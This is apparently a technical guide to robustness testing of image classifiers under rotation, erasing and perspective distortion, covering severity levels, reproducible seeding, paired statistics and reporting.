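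Another approach is to require a classifier to handle any alteration that people can handle. Hu and colleagues measured this limit by showing participants a picture for 200 milliseconds and asking whether it contained a car. They tested eight transformations, with 1,000 altered images for each, and five of the roughly 2,000 participants judged each image. An image-quality score measured how much each altered picture differed from its original, from 0 for no visible damage to 1. The researchers sorted the pictures by this score and set the limit where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

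The human limit for artificial frost was 0.84 on ImageNet pictures and 0.61 on CIFAR-10 pictures. For JPEG compression, it was 0.94 and 0.60. A limit measured on one dataset therefore can't simply be applied to another. None of the 13 classifiers tested met the resulting requirements with 95% confidence, although several came close.

The limit also depends on the design of the experiment. People who can look for as long as they like will recognise more than people who get 200 milliseconds, and "car or not" is an easier question than choosing among 1,000 names. If people get 95% of the originals right, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs a fall of about 2.3 points to detect a difference with 250 answers, but only half a point with 5,000. A larger experiment therefore tends to give a stricter limit, even if its participants see just as well.

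The bigger problem for the three operations here is that Hu and colleagues tested none of them. Their score suits changes such as noise, blur and brightness, which don't move the image's content. It would probably rate a slight rotation as heavy damage, because the content no longer lines up with the original. A tester can instead express the limit in degrees or erased area, but would then have to run the human experiment. Hu and colleagues put the viewing time at only 1,000 seconds per transformation (5,000 answers of 0.2 seconds each), but recruiting and screening participants takes much longer.

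Reusing human data from another operation is risky. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness* reuses human results only between corruptions with similar visual effects, such as two kinds of blur, and none of those corruptions resembles a rotation. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), which adjusts training labels to the strength of each transformation, uses human data where available and a model's accuracy otherwise.

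For rotation, a human limit may be of little use even if somebody measures it. Most people can recognise a car upside down, so the limit might be 180°, far more than most products need to handle.

Every tester can look at the images. If one person can name the object in all of 100 randomly chosen images at the highest severity level, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3% of the images at that level are unrecognisable to that person. This check takes a few minutes and catches the worst mistake, marking a classifier down on images that no longer show the object.

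#### A benchmark's levels

Many testers copy ImageNet-C's five levels. Using a published scale saves work and makes results comparable with other people's. It also keeps testers from choosing the levels after seeing the results, a kind of cherry-picking that Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped a standard set would prevent.

ImageNet-C does not include random erasing, rotation or perspective distortion, so a tester who adopts its five severity levels still has to choose the settings for each level. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses levels 1, 3 and 5 for mild, moderate and severe changes, and its corruption types include rotation and shear as well as fog and frost. The angle that counts as "severe rotation" on such a scale is the designer's choice, so it has to be reported with the result.

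It is also unclear whether the existing levels are well placed. Hu and colleagues found that the range in ImageNet-C stops short of what people tolerate for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, but goes beyond it for brightness. *SwordBench* (2026), however, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. These two findings are hard to reconcile for Gaussian noise, which both cover. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since people can perhaps recognize a car under noise that would hide something smaller.

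#### The point where the model fails

The tester can also raise the severity until the classifier fails. For a single image, Dünkel and colleagues record the lowest severity that produces a wrong label, much as Manitest does for geometric changes. For a whole dataset, they draw a histogram of failures against severity, which shows whether the failures cluster or spread out. A product team is more likely to care about the severity at which average accuracy drops below a requirement, such as 70%.

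This approach wastes little computing time, because the tester can put most of the levels where the curve bends. It is the natural choice for setting a refusal limit, but it works badly for comparing models because each model gets its own scale. Suppose model A falls below 70% at 20° and model B at 40°, and the tester divides each range into five equal steps. Level 3 is then 12° for A and 24° for B. A table of accuracy by level could make the two look alike, although B withstands twice the angle. For a comparison, the tester should report the failure angle as a result and run both models on the same scale.

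A sensible approach is to take most levels from the measured conditions, add one or two beyond them, and check by eye that images at the top level are still recognisable. If accuracy falls steeply between two levels in the first sweep, extra levels can go between them.

### Comparing levels across operations

Level 3 of rotation does not correspond to level 3 of erasing, because rotation is measured as an angle and erasing as a share of the image, and the levels for each were chosen separately.

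The same severity level can affect accuracy differently even for two kinds of noise. *SwordBench* measured the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise noticeably lowered accuracy from level 3, but shot noise did so only from level 4. How severe a corruption looks is also a poor predictor of its difficulty in VLM-RobustBench, a benchmark for models that take both images and text.

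Hendrycks and Dietterich used a reference model to adjust for differences in difficulty between corruptions. For each corruption, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divide the sum by that of AlexNet, an older network. For example, if a classifier has an average error of 30% under rotation and 40% under erasing, while the reference has 50% and 80%, the ratios are 0.6 and 0.5. Relative to the reference, the classifier does better on erasing than on rotation, even though it makes more errors on erasing. But the ratios depend on the reference model's strengths. If its developers had trained it on rotated pictures, its rotation error would be lower, and every other classifier would look worse at rotation.

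The tester can go further by matching the operations on human error. This means finding the rotation angle and the erased share that each lower human accuracy by, say, 5 points, then comparing the classifier's results at those two settings. Difficulty for people would replace the arbitrary level numbers, so a larger drop under one operation would mean that the classifier handles that operation worse relative to people. Matching would not correct for differences in how often the classifier saw each operation in training. The match would also hold only at the chosen point, since operations that are equally hard for people at a loss of 5 points may differ at a loss of 10. The method cannot be used if no angle lowers human accuracy by 5 points.

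Severity levels can be matched by how much of the image is lost, which needs no participants. Rotating a square picture by 20° moves about 12% of it out of the frame, so the matching erased rectangle would cover 12%. The two tests would still differ, because rotation removes only the corners, which often contain background, while a rectangle can cover the object. Rotation also turns everything that remains. No rotation removes more than about 17% of the picture, so larger erasures have no matching angle. Torchvision's perspective distortion removes none of the picture, so it can't be matched this way at any level.

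The safest comparison is between two classifiers under the same operation at the same setting. Two operations can still be compared on one classifier by finding the settings that lower its accuracy equally. For example, rotating the image by 20° might lower accuracy as much as erasing 15% of it. This describes the classifier in units that anyone can check, and it doesn't require the two changes to be equally hard in general.

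### A case from malware images

*Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (September 2026) shows how easily mismatched settings lead to a wrong conclusion. Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues turn malicious programs into greyscale pictures, with one pixel for each byte, and train a network to recognise the family a program belongs to. The network converts each picture into a list of 128 numbers, and the system assigns each program to the family of the picture with the most similar list. On 2,537 unaltered test pictures from 25 families, the system chose the right family 94% of the time.

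Deshagouni and colleagues altered the test pictures in four ways, including erasing, rotation and noise. The score stayed above 84% in every case. Rotation lowered it the most, while erasing and noise had a smaller effect. The researchers attribute this to the network's reliance on global structure rather than exact pixels.

The settings offer a simpler explanation for erasing. The rotation test turned each picture by a random angle within 10° of upright, so practically every picture changed. The erasing test had a probability of 0.1 and an area range of 2% to 20%, so nine pictures out of ten stayed intact. Even if the system had got every erased picture wrong, the expected score would have been

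$$0.9 \times 94\% + 0.1 \times 0\% = 84.6\%.$$

Only a tenth of the pictures had a region erased, so accuracy could fall by at most about ten points, however badly the network handled missing regions. Dividing the observed drop by 0.1 gives the drop on the erased pictures. If erasing had lowered the overall score from 94% to 93%, the score on the erased pictures would have fallen ten points, to 84%. Rotation can have lowered accuracy by about ten points at most. A smaller overall drop under erasing than under rotation therefore does not show that the network is more robust to erasing.

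Rotation also removes more area on average than erasing does. An erased picture loses an average of 11% of its area, but the average over the whole test set is only 1.1% because most pictures are not erased. Rotation by a random angle of up to 10° affects nearly every picture and pushes an average of 3.9% of a square frame out of view.

The ten-point limit is strict only if the pictures in the comparison set stayed intact. The system classifies each test picture by comparing it with the other test pictures, and Deshagouni and colleagues don't specify whether they altered those too. If they did, an intact picture could also be assigned to the wrong family because its best match had lost a piece. Since nine tenths of the possible matches were undamaged, this probably happened rarely, except in families with only a few pictures.

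The finding about rotation is better supported, because rotation did the most damage even though the training had included rotations over the same 10° range. However, it comes from a single training run. There is also no tilt measured in actual use to base the angle on, because the pictures come from program files, not a camera. A fairer comparison would set the probability to 1, erase fixed shares such as 5%, 10% and 20%, rotate the pictures by fixed angles, and leave the comparison set unaltered. The results could then be plotted side by side as two curves, each in its own units.

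### A worked set of levels

Suppose an app identifies packaged goods from square phone photos, and its developers have measured 1,000 uploads. Half of the photos tilt by less than 3°, 95% by less than 10° and 99% by less than 20°. The corresponding limits are 2%, 10% and 20% for the share of the picture that is hidden, and 6°, 21° and 30° for the slant of the package relative to the camera.

The slant needs translating into corner shifts. Let the two corners at one edge of the picture each move towards the other by a fraction $\delta$ of the side, so that this edge shrinks to $1 - 2\delta$ of its length. In a real photo, an edge looks shorter in proportion to its distance. If a flat square of side $w$ leans by an angle $\theta$ and its centre is at distance $D$ from the camera, the far edge appears

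$$\frac{2D - w\sin\theta}{2D + w\sin\theta}$$

times as long as the near one. Setting this equal to $1 - 2\delta$ gives

$$\sin\theta = \frac{2D}{w}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

The slant that a corner shift represents depends on the camera's distance from the package. When that distance equals the length of the package's side, a shift of 0.2 corresponds to a slant of 30°. At twice that distance, the same shift would require a slant of 90°, with the package edge-on to the camera. The table assumes the shorter distance.

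| Operation | Level | Setting | Picture lost | Fill | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | ±3° | 2.5% | 2.5% | Median tilt in the log |
| | 2 | ±10° | 7.3% | 7.3% | 95% of uploads tilt less |
| | 3 | ±20° | 12.3% | 12.3% | 99% of uploads tilt less |
| | 4 | ±30° | 15.5% | 15.5% | Beyond the log, to find a sudden collapse |
| | 5 | ±45° | 17.2% | 17.2% | Most area that a turn can remove |
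| Erasing | 1 | 2% of area | 2% | 2% | Median hidden share |
| | 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 95% of uploads lose less |
| | 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 99% of uploads lose less |
| | 4 | 35% | 35% | 35% | Beyond the log |
| | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Same share as in Zhong and colleagues' test |
| Perspective | 1 | Shift of 0.05 | 0% | 5% | Slant of 6°, the median |
| | 2 | 0.15 | 0% | 15% | 21°; 95% of uploads slant less |
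| | 3 | 0.20 | 0% | 20% | 30°; 99% of uploads slant less |
| | 4 | 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 42°, beyond the log |
| | 5 | 0.30 | 0% | 30% | 59°, near the edge-on limit of 0.33 |

Every image is tested at all five levels of each operation. The direction of rotation, the position of the erased square and the edge that shrinks are chosen at random. At levels 1 to 3, the same level is equally rare among the uploads for each operation, but not equally hard. Levels 4 and 5 match in neither rarity nor difficulty. A plain average over the five levels would count the rarest conditions as heavily as the most common ones, so an overall figure for the app needs weights.

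The erasing levels assume square patches (`ratio` set to 1 at both ends), and these have a side effect. For a square whose side is a fraction $a = \sqrt{s}$ of the frame, with $a$ below one half, the chance of covering the exact centre is

$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^2.$$

At level 1, the erased region has a 3% chance of hitting the middle of the picture, where the package usually is. The chance rises to 21% at level 2, 65% at level 3 and 100% from level 4 on. Doubling the erased area from 10% to 20% between levels 2 and 3 therefore triples the chance. A steep fall in performance between those two levels may have more to do with the region's position than with its area.

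The perspective levels are also a simplification. They narrow the far edge but do not flatten the whole package, which at a slant of 30° would look only 69% as high as its near edge is wide. A tester who wants both effects can also move the far edge towards the near edge. The picture then covers less of the frame, so the fill column needs recalculating.

Before the first run, somebody should look through a sample of images at level 5 of each operation. If the brand or product type is no longer recognisable with half the picture erased, the top level for erasing has to be lowered. It is better to find this out before anyone has seen the accuracy figures.

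## Running the sweep and scoring it

The results of a severity sweep are only useful if nothing but the perturbation changes between runs. The whole procedure fits in a short loop:

```
put the model in evaluation mode
fix the weights, the preprocessing and the library versions
plan = every (operation, level), including level 0

for image in test_images:
    for operation, level in plan:
        for draw in 1..K:                  # one draw is enough at level 0
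            seed   = stable_hash(image.name, operation, level, draw)
            params = choose_parameters(operation, level, seed)
            input  = preprocess(perturb(image, operation, params))
            probs  = model(input)
            save image.name, operation, level, draw, params,
                 label      = class with the highest probability,
                 confidence = highest probability,
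                 true_prob  = probability of the correct class,
                 correct    = (label == image.true_label)
```

With three operations, five levels above zero, five draws and 10,000 images, this makes 780,000 classifications.

### The steps in order

Freezing the model means fixing how its layers behave as well as its weights. Many networks contain dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages over the current batch of images. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` turns dropout off and makes batch normalisation use averages stored during training. Without it, the predicted label for one picture can depend on which other pictures are in its batch. The test must also leave out the training pipeline's random crops and flips, so that it uses the same preprocessing as the finished product.

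The loop perturbs each picture before preprocessing, because a camera tilts before any software resizes the photo. This order also gives two models with different input sizes the same altered photo. But preprocessing then changes the severity. Suppose a square patch covering 20% of a 256-pixel square picture is erased, and the pipeline then crops the picture to its central 224 pixels. The patch now covers between 19% and 26% of the classifier's input, depending on its position, and 25% on average. If the pipeline squeezes 4:3 landscape photos into a square, a 20° rotation applied beforehand becomes a tilt of 26° for horizontal edges and 15° for vertical ones.

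Perturbing after resizing and cropping avoids both effects, so it suits laboratory comparisons of models with the same input size. With either order, clean and altered pictures must go through the same preprocessing. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, which tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures with nine kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

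A seed determines which random numbers a program generates. The loop computes a separate seed for each distorted image by hashing the image's name, the operation, the level and the draw number. With a single seed set at the start of the run, each random number would depend on how many came before it, so changing the batch size or the number of parallel processes could give the same image a different rectangle. The model's name is left out of the hash so that every model gets identical images. The hash must be a stable one such as SHA-256, because Python's built-in `hash` normally gives a different number for the same text each time the program starts.

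Saving the angle, rectangle or corner positions protects against library updates that change the random numbers a seed produces. Wei and colleagues did not keep the seeds for their altered images, so anyone who repeats their test may get different pixels.

At level 0, each picture goes through the perturbation code at zero strength. The classifier should give it the same label as the untouched picture. If it doesn't, the code is changing the pictures in some other way, such as swapping colour channels or compressing them again, and the resulting errors would count towards the drop in accuracy at every level.

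Repeating the random draws reduces the uncertainty in accuracy only a little when most of it comes from the choice of images. Suppose that at some distortion level a classifier is always right on 6,000 of 10,000 images, always wrong on 2,000, and right in half of all draws on the other 2,000. Its accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of 0.46 percentage points from one draw per image and 0.41 from five. Treating the five draws as 50,000 separate images would give a standard error of 0.20, less than half the correct figure. Repeated draws are mainly useful for small test sets and for measuring the worst case.

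### Scores and what they leave out

The first score to report is accuracy at each level. Because it averages over all images, it can hide the failure of a single class. If a classifier gets 80% right in each of ten equally common classes and then stops recognising one of them altogether, overall accuracy falls only to 72%.

The drop from clean accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}(0) - \mathrm{acc}(s)$, isolates the effect of the perturbation but favours weak classifiers, which have less accuracy to lose. A classifier that falls from 90% to 72% loses 18 points, and one that falls from 60% to 48% loses 12, although the first is still much more accurate. Dividing the drop by clean accuracy gives 20% for both. This relative drop depends on how far accuracy can fall. With two equally common classes, random guessing is right half the time, so a classifier that starts at 80% and ends up guessing at random has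 a relative drop of only 37.5%. With 1,000 equally common classes, it would be almost 100%.

The area under the curve combines all levels into one number. Joining the measured points by straight lines and dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average height of the curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{s_m - s_0}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(s_j - s_{j-1})\,\frac{\mathrm{acc}(s_{j-1}) + \mathrm{acc}(s_j)}{2}.$$

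For the invented classifier with accuracies of 80%, 78%, 71% and 55% at 0°, 10°, 20° and 30°, the result is 72.2%. The other classifier, with 83%, 79%, 66% and 45%, gets 69.7%. If the sweep had stopped at 10°, the other classifier would have scored higher, 81% to 79%, so an area can't be interpreted without its range. Like a plain average over levels, the area also doesn't account for how common each angle is in use.

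Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, report the minimum, maximum and mean accuracy over 69 versions of a test set, together with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the accuracies divided by their mean. They treat a low coefficient as a sign of stability. It shouldn't be used alone, because a network can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. In their results, training the network ResNet50 on altered pictures tended to lower the coefficient, but it also lowered the minimum, mean and maximum accuracy.

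A tester can use unlabelled photos from users to measure how often the predicted label changes between the clean and the altered picture. But this measure counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong.

Worst-of-$k$ accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly in all $k$ random draws. If an image has probability $p_i$ of a correct label in one draw, the expected score is

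$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k}.$$

In the example with 2,000 undecided images, the score is 70% with one draw, 65% with two and 60.6% with five, so scores for different $k$ aren't comparable. An image that fails in one draw out of 50 also counts the same as one that fails in all 50.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

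$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while average confidence stays at 80%, the error is at least 10 points. The measure depends on the choice of bins, and it doesn't show whether a classifier is any good. One that guesses among ten equally common classes with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

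Calibration matters most when a product accepts only predictions above a fixed confidence. Wei and colleagues adjusted their classifiers' confidences using clean images, then tested the classifiers on photographs of pictures on a screen. With a threshold of 0.9, the adjustment reduced the error rate among accepted predictions from 7.9% to 5.4%. It had no effect when they set the threshold to accept 80% of clean images, because the adjustment preserved the order of the confidences and the threshold moved with them.

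Even two scores together can miss differences between models. Liao and Chen, in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, pasted objects onto new backgrounds and found four classifiers with the same accuracy and the same worst-case accuracy, but plots of how their responses varied with the backgrounds looked different for all four. For a rotation sweep, a tester can draw a chart with one row per image and one column per angle, coloured by whether the predicted label is correct. Unlike an accuracy curve, the chart shows whether images stay misclassified beyond some angle or are classified correctly again at larger angles.

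### Five ways an image can respond

Comparing each altered picture with its own original gives more detail than comparing two accuracies. Wei and colleagues sort the pairs into five response states. The table applies them to an invented test on 10,000 images:

| State | Clean image | Altered image | Share | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip, $h$ | right | wrong | 12% | 1,200 |
| Correction, $r$ | wrong | right | 2% | 200 |
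| Persistent error, $s$ | wrong | same wrong label | 10% | 1,000 |
| Changed error, $w$ | wrong | another wrong label | 8% | 800 |
| Retained correctness, $k$ | right | right | 68% | 6,800 |

(Here $s$ and $k$ are shares of images, not the severity and the number of draws.) The usual scores follow by addition:

- Clean accuracy is $h + k = 80\%$.
- Accuracy on the altered images is $r + k = 70\%$.
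- The drop is $h - r = 10$ points.
- The share of changed labels is $h + r + w = 22\%$.

The calculation doesn't work in reverse. With clean accuracy $a_0$, perturbed accuracy $a_1$ and the share of changed labels $F$, the state shares are

$$h = a_0 - k,\quad r = a_1 - k,\quad w = F - a_0 - a_1 + 2k,\quad s = 1 - F - k,$$

so $k$ remains unknown. Since no share can be negative, 80%, 70% and 22% allow any $k$ from 64% to 70%, which puts harmful flips anywhere between 10% and 16%. Without the share of changed labels, the upper limit would be 30%.

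The states also help in deciding what to look at next. A persistent error can't be due to the perturbation, since the classifier made the same mistake on the clean picture. Many changed errors mean the classifier's answers are unstable on images it never recognised. This doesn't affect accuracy, but it may annoy a user who takes three photos of the same object and gets three different wrong names.

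The saved confidences are still needed alongside the state counts. Wei and colleagues show this with two images of the same class and a system that accepts predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8. Both clean images get the right label, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. After the perturbation, one gets the right label at 0.6 and the other a wrong label at 0.8. The counts are one harmful flip and one retained correctness whichever image stays correct, but the effect on the system differs. If the image that started at 0.9 stays correct, the system now rejects a correct prediction it used to accept. If the other image does, the system accepts a wrong prediction for an image it used to get right.

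If a complete file is ruled out for storage or privacy reasons, the most useful extra count is the number of images in each class that the model classifies correctly both before and after the alteration. Wei and colleagues prove that, when the clean and altered predictions are available but can't be matched to each other, this count bounds the number of correct predictions that lose acceptance as tightly as all five states do. Splitting errors into persistent and changed ones can add information about accepted correct answers that became accepted errors, and it did so in 195 of the 450 combinations of model and condition they examined.

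### How certain the drop is

The ten-point drop in the example has a margin of error, which is smaller than it would be for two separate sets of images. For each image, the change in correctness is 1 for a harmful flip, −1 for a correction and 0 otherwise. Its variance is

$$h + r - (h - r)^2 = 0.12 + 0.02 - 0.01 = 0.13.$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.13/10{,}000}$, or 0.36 points, so the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 0.7 points. Treating the clean and altered results as separate samples would mean adding their variances:

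$$a_0(1 - a_0) + a_1(1 - a_1) = 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37,$$

which gives a margin of 1.2 points. A test with separate samples would need almost three times as many images to match the precision of the paired test. Pairing helps because a hard picture tends to stay hard and an easy one easy, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. In the tests of Wei and colleagues with digital damage, pairing reduced the variance to 0.32 of the unpaired figure on average, close to the 0.35 here. The benefit shrinks when almost every image fails. If accuracy fell from 80% to 2% without any corrections, the ratio would be 0.96.

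McNemar's test uses the same pairs to check whether harmful flips and corrections are equally common, as they should be if the perturbation has no effect on accuracy. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over a test that compares two accuracies as separate proportions. With $b$ harmful flips and $c$ corrections, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(|1200 - 200| - 1)^2}{1400} \approx 713.$$

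Subtracting 1 corrects for counts being whole numbers. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance can't plausibly explain this drop. The formula excludes the 8,600 images that the classifier got right both times or wrong both times.

The formula becomes unreliable when few images change between right and wrong. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 do. Suppose six of 100 images change from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. Ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as six to four 75% of the time, so the drop may well be noise.

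The same test can compare two models on identical altered images, where $b$ is the number of images that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. With a small test set, it often misses a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulates two classifiers whose true accuracies differ by two points. With 500 test items, McNemar's test detects the difference only about a quarter of the time, and when it does, the measured difference is on average 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 items, it detects the difference nearly 80% of the time.

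A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a perturbation is harmless. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two networks on images of the digestive tract, tests separately whether their accuracies differ by less than three points, the largest difference it considers clinically unimportant. A tester can do the same for a flat stretch of a severity curve. Suppose 5% of the images flip to wrong at 10° and 4.5% flip to right, a drop of half a point, and a change of up to two points is tolerable. With 10,000 images, the 90% interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 1 point, which lies within the tolerance. With 400 images it runs from −2 to 3 points, so the test can't rule out a loss that matters. (The usual equivalence test at the 5% level corresponds to a 90% interval.)

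These intervals account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs. A full sweep also involves many comparisons, and if 15 independent comparisons each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 54%. The tester should name the most important comparison beforehand, or use a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.05/15, for each one.

### Combining operations

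A phone photo can be tilted, taken at a slant and partly covered at the same time, and accuracy in that case doesn't follow from three separate curves. With five levels plus zero for each operation, a full grid has $6^3 = 216$ settings. One leaves the picture unaltered, 15 involve one operation, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three. If the order of the operations matters too, the number rises to

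$$1 + 15 + 2 \cdot 75 + 6 \cdot 125 = 916.$$

A fourth operation brings the unordered grid to 1,296 settings.

The order of these operations matters. For example, an erased rectangle ends up tilted only if the erasing comes before the rotation. Dai and Berleant tested both orders for rotation and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. In most products, the physical situation determines the order. A lamp post in front of a sign turns with the rest of the scene when the camera tilts, so erasing should come first. A finger on the lens stays in the same place in the image, so erasing should come last.

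The simplest way to avoid running the whole grid is to assume that the operations act independently and multiply. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, give the example of three perturbations that leave accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on their own, and predict $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 50.4\%$ for all three together. This formula works only if clean accuracy is close to 100%. For a classifier with 80% clean accuracy, it would predict 64% for two perturbations that have no effect at all. Multiplying the shares of clean accuracy that survive avoids this:

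$$\mathrm{acc}_{12} \approx \mathrm{acc}(0)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{acc}_1}{\mathrm{acc}(0)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{acc}_2}{\mathrm{acc}(0)}.$$

If accuracy is 80% on clean images, 71% after rotation and 60% after erasing, the predicted accuracy after both is 53%. This prediction will be too high if rotation makes the classifier rely more on the parts of the image that erasing removes. Two methods are designed to estimate such interactions from measurements.

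#### Predicting which combinations are safe

The older method predicts only whether accuracy stays above a required minimum. In *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion*, Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2024) combined six distortions: rotation by up to 90°, zoom, horizontal shift, vertical shift, brightness and artificial rain. They measured accuracy at 600 combinations, labelled each one reliable or unreliable, and trained a second classifier to predict the label of a new combination from the severity of each distortion.

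Reliable combinations were rare. With a required accuracy of 85% on CIFAR-10, only 27 of 600 random combinations passed, too few to learn from. The researchers therefore chose the combinations one after another with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smooth function from a few measurements and gives an uncertainty for every estimate. Each new combination $c$ was the one with the highest value of

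$$q(c) = \beta\,\sigma(c) + \mu(c) - h,$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the estimated accuracy, $\sigma(c)$ its uncertainty, $h$ the required accuracy and $\beta$ a weight. This favours combinations that look safe or that the model knows little about. It found 130 reliable combinations in 600 tries. The researchers then added artificial examples by interpolating between reliable ones.

The predictions were checked on a grid of 4,096 combinations, 212 of which were reliable on CIFAR-10. The F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and is 1 for perfect predictions, ranged from 0.53 to 0.80 over six datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.73 for random sampling with the same interpolation. The CIFAR-10 score was 0.76. If false alarms and misses were equally frequent, the method would have found about 160 of the 212 reliable combinations and wrongly labeled about 52 others as reliable. That may be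 accurate enough for deciding where to test next, but not for approving a product.

The classifier may have trained on the 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, since they are a tenth of that dataset's training set and it got 99% of them right. If so, its accuracy on new pictures would be lower, and fewer combinations would pass.

#### Predicting accuracy from single and paired tests

TestifAI, a framework by Arif and colleagues, measures accuracy on part of the grid and predicts the rest. In a grid of three perturbations with 216 settings, it measures the clean setting and all settings with one or two perturbations, 91 in total, and predicts accuracy for the 125 that combine all three. The predictor is a random forest that averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each training example consists of the perturbation severities applied to one image and whether the classifier labelled that image correctly.

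To save time, TestifAI processes the images in batches of 100 and stops a test when accuracy stays steady from one batch to the next. A test that stops after 400 images has a standard error of two percentage points at 80% accuracy. That precision is fine for mapping a large grid but too rough for comparing two releases of a model.

Arif and colleagues ran the full grids for four image tasks and one text task to check the predictions. Averaged over large regions of the grid, the error was below 7%. Predictions for more than 90% of the individual settings were within ten points of the measured accuracy, but this figure includes the settings used for training. If all the larger errors fell on the 125 predicted settings, up to a sixth of those would be off by more than ten points. Where all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher, the predicted average was off by as much as 10.9 points.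 The researchers also tuned the random forest using some measured three-way results, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

Skipping the three-way tests saved 58% of the classifications. Early stopping raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on the image tasks and made no difference on the text task. One full grid took about 47 hours to run, so the saving can be worthwhile. But the experiments didn't include rotation, perspective distortion or erasing, so the error for these operations is unknown. The nearest operations they included were shear, shifts and changes of scale.

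A tester can measure the 91 settings, use the forest to predict the rest, and then run the predicted settings that matter most for the decision. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of three-way tests to the training data improved the predictions. A person also has to look at the combined pictures, because three mild changes together can make an object unrecognisable. An automatic realism score isn't a reliable substitute, because in Arif and colleagues' examples, pictures with equal scores included both recognisable and unrecognisable ones.

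### What to report

Another person can repeat a sweep only if the report contains every choice that affects the pixels or the scoring. For the invented test above, with rotation by 20° as the perturbation, the entries could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and checksum of the weights file; training included rotations of up to 10° but no erasing or perspective distortion |
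| Test images | 10,000 phone photos, with a list of file names and labels; none excluded |
| Operation | Torchvision 0.21, `rotate`, bilinear interpolation, black fill, frame not enlarged, applied to every image |
| Order | Rotate, resize to 256 pixels, crop to 224, normalise |
| Severity | Exactly 20°, random direction; 99% of uploads tilt less |
| Randomness | One draw per image; seed from SHA-256 of image name, operation, level and draw |
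| Result | 1,200 harmful flips, 200 corrections, 1,000 persistent errors, 800 changed errors, 6,800 retained |
| Uncertainty | Drop of 10.0 points, 95% margin 0.7, paired; one of 15 planned comparisons |
| Acceptance rule | Confidence of at least 0.8; threshold set on 2,000 other clean photos |
| Combined tests | Erase, then slant, then rotate; 91 settings measured, 125 predicted |

The file with one row per classification should accompany the table, ideally with the altered pictures. Wei and colleagues had not fully documented their original software environment and preprocessing, but they still had the images and the saved predictions. When they repeated the procedure on those images, the results matched the saved predictions for all 44 models. Storing 10,000 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels at each of 15 levels takes less than 23 gigabytes without compression.

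## Results for rotated and warped images

The most detailed published rotation test is by Engstrom and colleagues, whose work circulated in 2017 and appeared at a conference in 2019. They rotated test images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST (a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits) by up to 30° in either direction and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. The ImageNet model was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Many later models are more accurate on clean images, so its scores are dated, but the experiment still shows clearly how rotation failures are distributed across images and angles.

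For each image, the researchers tried 31 equally spaced angles, 2° apart, and five shifts in each of two directions, which makes 775 combinations. They filled the empty areas with black and computed in-between pixels with bilinear interpolation. Models with standard training scored as follows:

| Dataset | Unaltered | One random angle | Correct at all 31 angles | Correct at all 775 combinations |
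|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 95.68% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% | 31.42% |

### One random angle or all of them

On ImageNet, accuracy falls by 8 points when each image is rotated by one random angle, and by 31 points when the model must label the image correctly at all 31 angles. An image that the model mislabels at only one angle has a 97% chance of counting as correct under the first measure but always counts as wrong under the second.

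The 67.90% figure is relevant to a user who takes a single photo, provided that tilts are spread evenly over the whole range. The 44.98% figure is relevant if somebody can choose the angle to get a wrong label, or if a camera films a turning object and sets off an alarm at the first wrong label.

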